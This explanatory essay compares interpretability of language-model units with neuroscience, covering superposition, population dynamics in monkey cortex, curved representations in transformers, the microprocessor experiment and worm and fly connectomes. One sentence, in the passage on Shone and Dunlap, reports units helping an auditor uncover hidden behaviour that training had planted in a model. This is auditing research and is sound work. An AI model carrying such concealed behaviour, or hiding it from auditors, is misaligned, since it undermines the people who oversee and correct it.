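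According to the post, the router may also account for some of the apparent selectivity of units in mixture-of-experts models. If a router sends mostly medical text to one expert, that expert's units will look specialised whatever they do. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with an ordinary clustering program, and the units looked almost as selective. Nobody had yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends less on what the token is. In that model, counting the expert that handles every token raises the share of active units kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If all the units are ranked together instead of layer by layer, 12% is enough.

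### The critics

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's work was interesting but didn't significantly change the big picture, according to *Media Monitor*. International Business Times UK reports that he also thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely. Chris Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton objected that it gives the public an unrealistic view of the field.

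Cammarata's 90% is the share of poles that someone can label, whereas Hilton estimates that people can explain less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings. These figures are compatible, because someone could label nearly every pole and still be unable to explain much of what the model does.

Potts had a stronger case in October than he would have now, because the essay appeared before the companion paper and called itself a working hypothesis. Later tests have measured some of its claims. They have done less to answer Nanda, because a short label for a unit's strongest activations explains only a little, and a person would need a very large number of these labels. Cammarata himself told MIT Technology Review that the news is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of units matter.

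### What a readable unit leaves unexplained

Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, so combinations clearly matter for facts. Most of the units involved represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can read them, but no single unit contains the fact. A unit's label also doesn't show how strongly the unit affects the others or in what order. Finding that out requires tracing the whole computation.

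The figures for readable poles do not cover attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information from one position in a text to another. The residual stream, which the units write to, may be harder to read than the units themselves. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition probably occurs in the stream and probably does not occur in the units, partly because compression is more necessary in the stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the stream has 4,096 numbers for each token, while some 459,000 units add to it. At most 4,096 of their contributions can point in directions at right angles to one another, so the rest have to overlap. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference for the network to work well.

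If that is right, the two sides may be describing different parts of the same model. Single units could be mostly readable while the stream connecting them is as crowded as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

Labels may also fail on unfamiliar inputs, because a label based on ordinary text describes only how a unit behaves on ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one original aim of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations. Testing a brain cell with ninety pictures has the same limitation, and testing a unit on 10 billion tokens reduces it but does not remove it.

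Even incomplete labels can be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose single units by what makes them fire and what they add to the answer. These units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adjusting single units changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The units also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour that further training had put into a model.

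### The same measures in brains and artificial networks

In Niediek's study, fewer than a quarter of the brain units responded to exactly one picture, whereas Cammarata finds one main function for about 90% of poles. These figures make artificial units look easier to label than brain cells, but a fair comparison needs the same measure for both systems. A brain cell that did not respond in Niediek's study may have a clear meaning that none of the pictures showed.

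In 2023, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues devised an automatic score for how interpretable a visual unit is and checked it against a large collection of human judgements. They then searched convolutional networks for directions, each a weighted combination of units, that scored better than single units, and found them. Their conclusions largely held for three sets of recordings from the visual systems of brains. The researchers suggest that brains may use superposition too.

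That inference is weaker for brains than for artificial networks. A rotation of the a + b and a − b kind would also make combinations more readable than single cells, without any superposition. Brain recordings also miss most of the cells in an area, so a combination of a hundred recorded cells might stand in for one unrecorded cell with a clear meaning. Researchers can rule this out in an artificial network because they record every unit.

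If the brain could use any rotation of its representation equally well, single cells would carry arbitrary mixtures of variables, and two animals would have no reason to have the same mixtures. Khosla, Williams and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. Suppose one animal has a cell for a and a cell for b, where a and b vary independently and by the same amount. If another animal has the same two cells, each cell's responses correlate perfectly with those of its match. If the other animal's cells instead respond to a + b and a − b, the best correlation for each cell is about 0.71, although the two pairs carry the same information. Most methods for comparing whole populations would miss this difference.

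Researchers found that brains favour certain axes over others, in both vision and hearing, and that convolutional networks do too. The axes of networks trained on natural images and sounds also lined up with those of the brain. So the responses of single units are not arbitrary in either kind of system, which supports studying units one at a time. But the shared axes may still not be readable, because two brains and a network could all contain a unit that responds in the same way but has no short description.

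Sparse activity may explain some of this agreement. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, treats it as a feature that the two kinds of system share. They probably differ in how sparse they are, though the available figures measure different things. Lennie estimated that at most perhaps 1% of cells in the human cortex can be strongly active at once, whereas the largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its units for each token to keep its predictions nearly intact. Ordinary training doesn't penalize activity in artificial units, so networks are under less pressure than brains to keep most of their units inactive.

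## Whether population dynamics hide the computation or explain it

Even good labels for single units don't describe how the units' activity changes together over time. Neuroscientists call this joint change population dynamics. They treat the activity of a group at one instant as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so a second of activity becomes a path through that space. Studying these paths has led to some of the clearest explanations of what a group of brain cells is doing. But people also often cite population dynamics as a reason brains are hard to explain, since nobody can picture a path through 1,000 dimensions or work it out by studying one cell at a time.

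### Two units and a circle

The standard equation for a recurrent network, meaning one with loops, gives the speed at which each unit's activity changes:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σₖ Jᵢₖrₖ + Σₖ Bᵢₖuₖ, where rₖ = h(xₖ)

Here xᵢ is the internal activity of unit i, and rᵢ = h(xᵢ) is its firing rate, where h is a fixed function. The term −xᵢ makes the activity fade when nothing sustains it. Each J is the weight of a connection from one unit to another, the u's are inputs from outside the network, and the B's are the weights on those inputs. The equation describes smooth firing rates, so it leaves out individual spikes.

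Take two units with no outside input, and let each unit's rate equal its activity, measured relative to a baseline so that it can be negative. Each unit excites itself with a weight of 1, which exactly cancels the fading. Unit 1 also excites unit 2 with a weight of 1, and unit 2 inhibits unit 1 with a weight of −1. The equation then reduces to:

dx₁/dt = −x₂  dx₂/dt = x₁

The table follows the two units from two different starting points:

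| Time | Unit 1, start A | Unit 2, start A | Unit 1, start B | Unit 2, start B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.84 | −0.84 | 0.54 |
| 2 | −0.42 | 0.91 | −0.91 | −0.42 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 0.14 | −0.14 | −0.99 |
| 4 | −0.65 | −0.76 | 0.76 | −0.65 |
| 5 | 0.28 | −0.96 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

Someone who recorded only unit 1 would have trouble saying what it stands for, because it is more active after start A at time 0 but more active after start B by time 3. Plotting the two units' activities against each other explains this reversal. Their squares always add up to 1, so the pair moves around a circle, at the same speed and in the same direction from either start. In a real recording, each cell may mix several rotations of different speeds, which makes its trace look even more arbitrary.

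### Rotations in the motor cortex

In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues looked for circles of this kind in the part of the monkey brain that controls the arm. Most theories of this area held that each cell's firing rate represents some property of the movement, such as the hand's direction or speed, but researchers disagreed about which one. A typical cell's rate rises and falls several times during one reach, and knowing which reaches make it fire most while the monkey prepares barely helps predict which will do so during the movement. Churchland and colleagues suggested that the cells instead form a dynamical system, in which the present state largely determines the next one, and that preparation sets the starting state.

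They analysed 469 single cells from four monkeys and 364 signals from implanted electrode arrays, some of which mixed several cells. The monkeys made between 27 and 108 kinds of reach per data set, some straight and some curving around barriers. To find rotations, they reduced each data set to the six patterns of activity that accounted for most of the variation. They then fitted the equation dx/dt = Mx, requiring any two dimensions to have equal and opposite influences on each other. In two dimensions, this constraint produces the circle above and leaves only its speed to be fitted.

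The state of the population rotated for about one to one and a half turns, beginning just before the arm moved. It turned in the same direction for every kind of reach, even for reaches in opposite directions. On average, one plane captured 28% of the variation, and the two or three planes with rotations together captured 50 to 70%. Neither simulated cells tuned to the hand's velocity nor recorded arm muscle activity produced consistent rotations.

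Faster reaches were a good test, because most theories predict that the activity will unfold faster too. The population activity rotated at about the same speed for fast and slow reaches, but in larger circles for fast ones. Churchland and colleagues also showed that adding two rotations of fixed speed could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. That result is weaker than it sounds, because they could fit a new size and starting angle for every kind of reach.

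Critics replied that rotations can have simpler causes. If some cells always peak early in a reach and others late, the population's state first moves in the direction of the early cells and then swings towards the late ones. This traces part of a circle whatever the cells are computing. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* proposes that a wave of activity crossing the cortex could produce this order by reaching some cells before others. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* challenges the claim that rotation is a special property of cortical populations.

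Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, granted part of the objection, because rotations appeared when they simulated velocity-tuned cells with varying delays. They then devised a test that shuffles responses among the kinds of reach, separately for each cell, while keeping the overall relationships between cells. If a single rule determines how activity develops from each reach's starting point, it should fit the real data better than the shuffled data. The rotations in the velocity simulation did not depend on which responses belonged to which reach, and Michaels and colleagues concluded that a dynamical system explains the recorded activity better than velocity tuning does.

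The source of the rotations is less clear. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) built networks that steered a model arm using sensory signals from the limb. They argued that the rotations may reflect this feedback and exchanges with other brain areas, as well as the motor cortex's own wiring. Churchland and colleagues had noted that feedback from the moving arm cannot explain the first 150 milliseconds or so, because the hand has not moved yet. But they too left open whether the activity loops through the spinal cord or deeper parts of the brain.

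Rotations also don't describe everything the motor cortex does. They are weak or absent when a monkey grasps an object, even though single cells' responses are about as varied as during reaching. In the neighbouring supplementary motor area, single cells respond much like those in the motor cortex during reaches, but the population's activity does not rotate. A researcher who compared the two areas cell by cell might conclude that they do the same job.

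### Finding where the activity comes to rest

Rotation is easy to recognise once somebody thinks to look for it. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) gives a method for explaining a trained recurrent network without guessing the shape of its activity in advance. The method is to find fixed points, which are states where the activity would stay still. Near a fixed point, a complicated network behaves almost like a linear one, which mathematicians know how to solve completely.

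Their procedure starts by writing the equation of the network as dx/dt = F(x) and defining a number that measures how fast the state is moving:

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

The value of q is zero only at a fixed point. A program picks a state the network passed through while doing its task, adjusts it to make q smaller, and repeats this from many other starting states. States where q is small but not zero are also useful, because a network can remember something for a few seconds using activity that drifts very slowly.

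The last step is to ask what happens after a small push away from each fixed point. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a system of two variables:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂  dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

Both speeds are zero at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). Close to (0, 0), x₁² is tiny, so the first equation is nearly dx₁/dt = x₂ and the system is nearly linear. A push along one direction then halves about every 0.5 units of time, while a push along another doubles about every 1.9. Such a point is called a saddle. At the other two points, the same calculation shows that every small push dies away, so these are attractors. The system therefore settles into one of two stable states, and the saddle lies on the boundary between them.

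Sussillo and Barak then trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three independent bits, each of which a brief pulse could set to +1 or −1. The search found eight attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Most of the other 18 fixed points were saddles between them. To check that the network used the saddles, they gradually strengthened the pulse that flips one bit. As the pulse grew stronger, the network's state came closer to a saddle and then crossed over to the new memory. Nobody had designed this mechanism, and explaining it takes far fewer words than listing what all 1,000 units do.

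Two of the fixed points had no obvious use. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on harder ones, where activity may spread over many more dimensions.

### A decision that depends on context

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, applied the method to a question about real brains. Two monkeys watched a cloud of moving red and green dots for three-quarters of a second. Depending on a cue, they judged either which way most of the dots were moving or which colour was more common, and answered by looking at one of two targets. The motion could favour one target and the colour the other, so the monkeys had to use only the kind of evidence the cue indicated.

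The researchers recorded 388 single cells and 1,014 mixed signals in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal region that helps direct the gaze. They made most of the recordings in separate sessions and combined them afterwards. Single cells showed mixed selectivity, responding to blends of motion, colour, cue and choice. The researchers therefore looked for four directions in the population's activity, one for each variable, and could separate the variables this way even though single cells mixed them.

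The recordings did not fit the common theory that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore pushed the population further along the motion direction than moderate motion that it was supposed to use, yet the ignored motion barely affected the choice. The motion and choice directions also stayed nearly the same when the cue changed. This did not fit another explanation that Mante and colleagues considered, in which one of the directions turns so that only relevant evidence points towards a choice.

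They then used backpropagation to train a recurrent network to give the right answer on a similar task, without specifying how to compute it. Its activity followed paths much like those in the monkeys. Under either cue, the network had a row of states where activity barely changed on its own, with an attractor at each end, one for each choice. Evidence moved the activity along this row and the activity stayed where the evidence left it, so its position stored a running total of the evidence.

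The network ignored irrelevant evidence through what happened just after the evidence arrived. Let x be the position along the row and y the distance away from it, and suppose that:

dx/dt = wy  dy/dt = −y

A burst of motion pushes the state to x = 0.2 and y = 1. As the distance y then fades to zero, it moves x by a total of w. If w is 0.5 under the motion cue, x ends at 0.7, and the burst counts as evidence. If w is −0.2 under the colour cue, x returns to 0, and the burst has no lasting effect. The cue can change w without changing any connection, because it moves the units to steeper or flatter parts of their response curves. Mante and colleagues call the direction that determines an input's lasting effect the selection vector. In this example it is (1, w), since a push to (x, y) always ends at x + wy.

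This is among the clearest explanations of the prefrontal cortex, but the selection vector comes from the artificial network. Nobody perturbed the activity of the monkeys' cells to see where it would settle. The network also matched the monkeys imperfectly. Its motion and colour signals persisted, whereas the monkeys' faded before the dots disappeared. In one monkey, the colour signal resembled a choice signal so closely that the researchers could not rule out early filtering of colour.

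In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) later fitted linear models directly to prefrontal recordings and found two mechanisms that performed equally well. One changes the recurrent dynamics with the context, much as the trained network does. The other relies on subtle changes in the inputs, a weak version of the filtering that the earlier study had seemed to reject. In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) also found that the activity encoding the decision first moves along a straight line as evidence builds up, then rotates into other directions.

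Different mechanisms can fit the same recordings. Telling the two prefrontal mechanisms apart would be fairly easy in an artificial network, where a researcher can hold the inputs constant and change only the cue. In a monkey, a researcher would have to measure the inputs to the prefrontal cortex precisely enough to detect a subtle change, or control many cells at once.

### How many dimensions a brain uses

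These explanations all reduce the activity of a large population to a few dimensions, which might work only because the tasks are simple and the recordings are small. A monkey that only has to judge dots has little need for many dimensions of neural activity.

In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* (2024), Manley, Demas and colleagues imaged up to a million cells across the cortex of spontaneously moving mice. About half of the variation in neural activity lay in 16 dimensions, which were related to the animals' behaviour. But the number of dimensions with a reliable signal kept rising, without levelling off, as the researchers included more cells. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, more than 90% of the dimensions were unrelated to the mice's movements or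 to what they sensed. Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, suggests they might reflect internal states such as hunger or motivation, but says nobody knows.

Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion from recordings of more than 8,000 cells in mice. They estimate that dimensionality levels off by the time a recording includes a few thousand cells. The two studies measured different things, as Dahmen and colleagues point out. Manley and colleagues counted every dimension with a reliable signal, however faint. Dahmen and colleagues used the participation ratio, which gives more weight to dimensions with more variation:

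D = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² ÷ Σᵢ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the amount of variation along dimension i. Suppose that 16 dimensions share half of the variation equally and that 1,000 faint ones share the other half equally. There are 1,016 dimensions in total, but D is only about 63. With 10,000 faint dimensions, the total rises to 10,016 and D to about 64. The number of dimensions in a recording can therefore keep growing without much changing the participation ratio.

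Even by the participation ratio, activity in a local patch of mouse cortex has at least hundreds of dimensions. Dahmen and colleagues trace this number to how strongly the cells excite and inhibit one another. In their theory, D ÷ N = (1 − R²)², where D is the number of dimensions, N is the number of cells, and R is the strength of the feedback loops between cells. Activity becomes unstable at R = 1. A patch of 10,000 cells would have about 360 dimensions at R = 0.9 and about 5,600 at R = 0.5. Strong loops therefore leave the activity with far fewer dimensions than cells, but still far too many to plot.

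Someone who wants to know how a mouse decides to turn a wheel may be able to ignore the faint dimensions of its brain activity, just as a researcher who studies verb agreement in a language model can ignore most of its units. But a complete account of the mouse would have to include the faint dimensions, because they contain half of the variation and nobody has shown that they have no function. The dominant dimensions may at least be easier to interpret than single cells. *Revisiting the high dimensional geometry of population responses* finds that activity in the mouse's primary visual cortex has substantially fewer dimensions than earlier work suggested, and that its main patterns encode visual features much more accurately than single cells do.

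Counting dimensions can also make activity look more complicated than it is. An essay in The Transmitter compares the problem to an article printed on a sheet of paper folded into a crane. The usual methods would find the crane's three dimensions, but a reader has to unfold the paper into two to read the article. Similarly, the two units in the first example occupy a plane, but a single number, the angle, gives their position on the circle.

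### Circles and curves in artificial networks

Artificial networks contain shapes like these too, and researchers have had more success working out what they are for. The best-known case is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), for which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the total starts again from 0 whenever it reaches 113, as hours do at 12.

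The network had learned to add by rotating. On a clock, each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so 9 o'clock is at 270 degrees and five more hours add 150. The total of 420 degrees is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. To add a and b, the network represented each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, then combined these to get the sine and cosine of the two angles' sum. It gave each possible answer c a score of cos(θ(a + b − c)), where θ is the turn for one step. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

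With 113 numbers on one circle, each step is only about 3.2 degrees, so a wrong answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network dealt with this by using several circles, each with a different step size, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them. If one step on a second circle turns 30 times as far, the answer that is off by one scores about −0.1 there. An answer that is off by 15 scores 0.99 on the second circle but only 0.67 on the first.

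Nanda and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the computation. When they removed the circles that the network relied on, its answers were no better than guesses, whereas removing the other frequencies slightly improved its answers. But Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that changing a network's design could lead it to a different method of modular addition, which also used circles.

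Modular addition is a toy problem, but a commercial language model contains a similar shape. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text of a fixed width. Because the model receives tokens rather than a picture of the page, it has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains and how long a line can be, then work out whether the next word fits. If lines hold 50 characters and the current one has 46, a space and a six-letter word won't fit.

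The model represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position on a curve that winds through a few dimensions of its activity. A sparse autoencoder divides this curve among features that are each active over one range of counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, hippocampal cells that each fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Labelling the features one at a time would produce a long list of ranges, while the curve describes them all with one quantity, the position in the line.

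If the count were represented along a straight line, a unit with a threshold could detect "more than 44" but not "exactly 44". On a curve such as a circle, a threshold in the right direction can separate one point from all the others. The model also uses curves to compare the current count with the width of the line of text. Some components of its attention layers, called heads, twist the count's curve relative to the width's so that the two align when the end of the line is near.

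Transformers have no loops like those in the standard equation, so these changes happen from layer to layer and not over time within one circuit. Researchers therefore can't search directly for fixed points, but they can intervene on the model. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their account by changing the model's internal activity. They also found sequences of characters that disrupt the count, which they call visual illusions. They could run these experiments on the system they wanted to explain, whereas Mante and colleagues could run them only on their trained network and not on the brain.

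Other models don't always have such a neat curve. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for one in three open models, using four ordered quantities: the depth of nested brackets, indentation, position in a table and the size of a number. They found curves with features that resembled place cells when the model could work out the quantity from the current token. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract it from meaning, the activity had more dimensions or no coherent shape. The twisting was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B than in the other models.

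Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, repeated the line-breaking study on open models and found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it breaks lines. They also compared features that track position with their automatically generated descriptions, and found that some of the descriptions failed. A feature that is active only between, say, the 30th and 40th characters of a line responds to all sorts of words, so a labeller who looks only at the words could easily mistake it for a polysemantic feature.

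## Whether full knowledge of the parts is enough

A labeller can mistake a position feature for a polysemantic one even when every weight and activation of the model is available. Complete data can be just as unhelpful when the parts are far simpler than an artificial unit. A computer chip is a good test of this, because each of its parts is either on or off and people already know how the whole chip works.

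### From one gate to any computation

A NAND gate has two binary inputs. It outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise, and there is nothing more to know about it. Five NAND gates can add two one-digit binary numbers, a and b:

p = NAND(a, b), q = NAND(a, p), r = NAND(b, p), sum = NAND(q, r), carry = NAND(p, p)

| a | b | p | q | r | Sum digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
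| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In binary, 1 + 1 is 10, so the last row has a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1. Both digits of the answer depend on gate p, which is off only when both inputs are on. Someone who recorded only p would be unlikely to guess that it was part of an adder.

NAND gates can compute any function from a fixed number of binary inputs to a binary output. One way is to write out the function's truth table, build a group of gates to detect each row whose output is 1, and connect the groups so that any of them can turn the final output on. With memory added, gates can do whatever an ordinary computer does.

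Most of the functions that binary parts can compute have no short description. With 20 binary inputs, a function's table has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, rows, and each way of filling in the answers gives a different function. There are far more of these functions than there are short descriptions. If people write the descriptions in binary digits too, fewer than one function in 500 can have a description even ten digits shorter than its list of answers. Useful functions are not a random sample of these, and some, like addition, are very easy to describe. But addition is easy to describe because the function itself is simple, and it would be just as easy if the adder's parts were not binary.

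### A chip studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the 1970s processor that ran the Apple I. They already knew what a good explanation of the processor looks like. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending the numbers in two registers (small stores) to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains an eight-digit adder made of one-digit adders, which are made of gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording could therefore judge each method by how close it came to this explanation.

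Jonas and Kording also had all the data a neuroscientist could want. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors were connected. A simulator could use this map to calculate the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of the same animal. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so it ran the first ten seconds of each without a player.

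They first analyzed the wiring, using an algorithm designed to find cell types in connectomes. It sorted the transistors around three registers into groups with similar connections. Some groups made sense, such as one of transistors that store a digit between ticks of the chip's clock and another of transistors that turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the groups reflected where each transistor sat in the circuit. They revealed nothing about the chip's instructions or arithmetic.

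Next, they disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture:

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | about 1,565 |

The 186 transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, but a neuroscientist might conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong. Suppose a transistor matters only when an adder carries a 1 out of its fourth column. A game that does such a sum while starting up will fail without that transistor, and a game that doesn't will run normally. Testing a fourth game would probably change the list of transistors that seem specialised.

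To plot tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared a transistor's firing rate with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors' firing rates depended strongly on brightness, and some peaked at one particular level, much as cells in the visual cortex respond most to one angle. None of the five transistors that Jonas and Kording displayed had a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspect that the games use different transistors at different stages, and that the screen happens to be brighter or darker at those stages.

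Correlations between the chip's transistors were no more helpful. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet many more transistors switched at the same moment than would have if each acted independently. Recordings from real neurons show the same combination, which researchers often take as a clue to how the cells interact. But the chip's transistors also produce it, even though they interact in a very simple way.

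Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity in several regions of the chip, as a brain scanner does. The averages had rhythms that resembled brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. They then tested whether one region's past activity helped to predict another's. The test correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, a register that collects results, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

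Finally, they reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six dimensions and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One dimension closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. In a brain, such a match would count as evidence that the neurons encode an important variable. Both matches were real and both signals are important, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the processor adds two numbers or selects its next instruction.

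### Whether the chip is a fair test

One objection to the comparison is that engineers designed the chip, while evolution produced the brain. Jonas and Kording agree that the two differ greatly. A typical neuron has thousands of inputs, whereas a transistor has three terminals. Brains are much slower than chips but do far more at once, and the parts of a large brain are more specialised than those of the processor.

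They reply that most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one type of part instead of hundreds, it has no noise, and researchers can do anything they like to it. They also see little reason to think the methods would give more meaningful results on a brain, since brain areas contain many kinds of cells too and the division of labour between them is only approximate.

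This reply works better for some methods than for others. The instructions for Donkey Kong are in the game's memory, not in the processor's wiring, so disabling transistors could not have revealed a part specific to Donkey Kong. A brain stores much of what it has learned in the same synapses that do the processing, so damage to one place might remove a single skill more often in a brain than in a chip. The reply works less well for the correlations and the six dimensions, which were misleading for reasons unrelated to where the program was stored.

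Neuroscientists also usually choose simpler tasks than a whole video game. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, such as addition. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped, because the researchers could then have looked for one. The clearest results on population dynamics came from simple tasks and a specific idea about what to look for.

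The chip has a short explanation that the methods missed. Lillicrap and Kording later argued that large trained networks have no short explanation. When standard methods fail on a brain or a language model, the failure alone can't show whether no short explanation exists or researchers haven't found it yet.

### The worm's map and its missing signals

The simulator could reproduce the chip from its wiring because every transistor follows the same known rule. Nerve cells follow different rules, and a wiring map leaves out most of those rules. This matters even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Researchers can recognise each neuron, and the neurons connect in nearly the same way in every animal. Most of the worm's wiring map has been public since 1986. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) expected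 such a map to be necessary, but perhaps not sufficient, for understanding a nervous system.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how neurons affect one another's activity, which the map leaves out. They engineered worms whose neurons glow when active and can be activated with light. Every 30 seconds, they activated one neuron in the worm's head with a laser and watched the rest. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. By a strict standard, 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, were functionally connected, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the other's activity.

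They compared the results with a simulation based on the wiring map. It used the number of synapses between two cells as the strength of their connection, and the cells' active genes to predict whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. It also included signals that travel along indirect routes. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but the predicted sizes matched the real sizes very poorly overall. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing the average response every time, the simulation scored below 0.

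Wrong guesses about the connection strengths could have caused this mismatch, so Randi and colleagues used a program to find the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding connections. The match improved but was still poor. Some of the signals evidently travelled outside these connections.

Neurons can also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a suitable receptor. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that activating it would have no effect on three types of cell, but all three responded strongly. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, these cells' responses were weaker or absent. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four wiring maps. Randi and colleagues found 53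 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through such signals, some of them in less than a second.

The comparison has weaknesses. The simulation needed assumptions about how quickly cells respond, and some may have been wrong. The worms were also unhealthy, crawling at less than a fifth of the normal speed when free to move. But some of the mismatch doesn't depend on the simulation, since many pairs of cells with a direct synapse showed no functional connection. Drifting signals may matter less in larger brains, where they have further to travel.

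Researchers have since compared other models with these measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates the same experiment for a core group of neurons that control crawling, activating each in turn. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) uses the wiring to simulate which neurons become active together. These groups differ from those in the measured signals, which include the effects of neuropeptides.

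The worm's wiring map is complete, but it fails to predict the worm's signals, mostly because data about the worm's parts are still missing. Adding the measured signals to the map would give a researcher who wants to explain the worm's behaviour a better description of what affects what, but that description would have over a thousand entries and would not explain what the signals are for.

### Predicting a fly's behaviour from its wiring

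The fruit fly's wiring has been more informative. In 2024 researchers published a connectome of an adult fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned it into a working simulation with very few assumptions. The simulated cells are all identical. Each adds up its inputs, loses some of the total over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A connection's strength depends on its number of synapses, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on the chemical that the sending cell probably releases.

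The researchers took most of the numbers in the model from earlier experiments and chose only one themselves, the effect of a single synapse. At that value, one synapse raises a cell's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. A resting cell is 7 millivolts below threshold, so it needs input through about 160 synapses at once to fire.

They first activated the simulated cells that taste sugar. In a real fly, activating these cells makes the animal extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. In the simulation, it activated MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the base of the proboscis. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the actual wiring.

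For a broader test, they used light to activate 106 types of cell in real flies, one type at a time, and recorded whether the proboscis moved:

| Prediction | Proboscis moved | Proboscis didn't move |
|---|---|---|
| It will move | 10 | 1 |
| It won't move | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. But most cells have nothing to do with the proboscis, so always predicting "it won't move" would have been right for 87%. Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of all 164 predictions they could test agreed with experiments, but their figure of 84%, which leaves out this easy set, is more informative.

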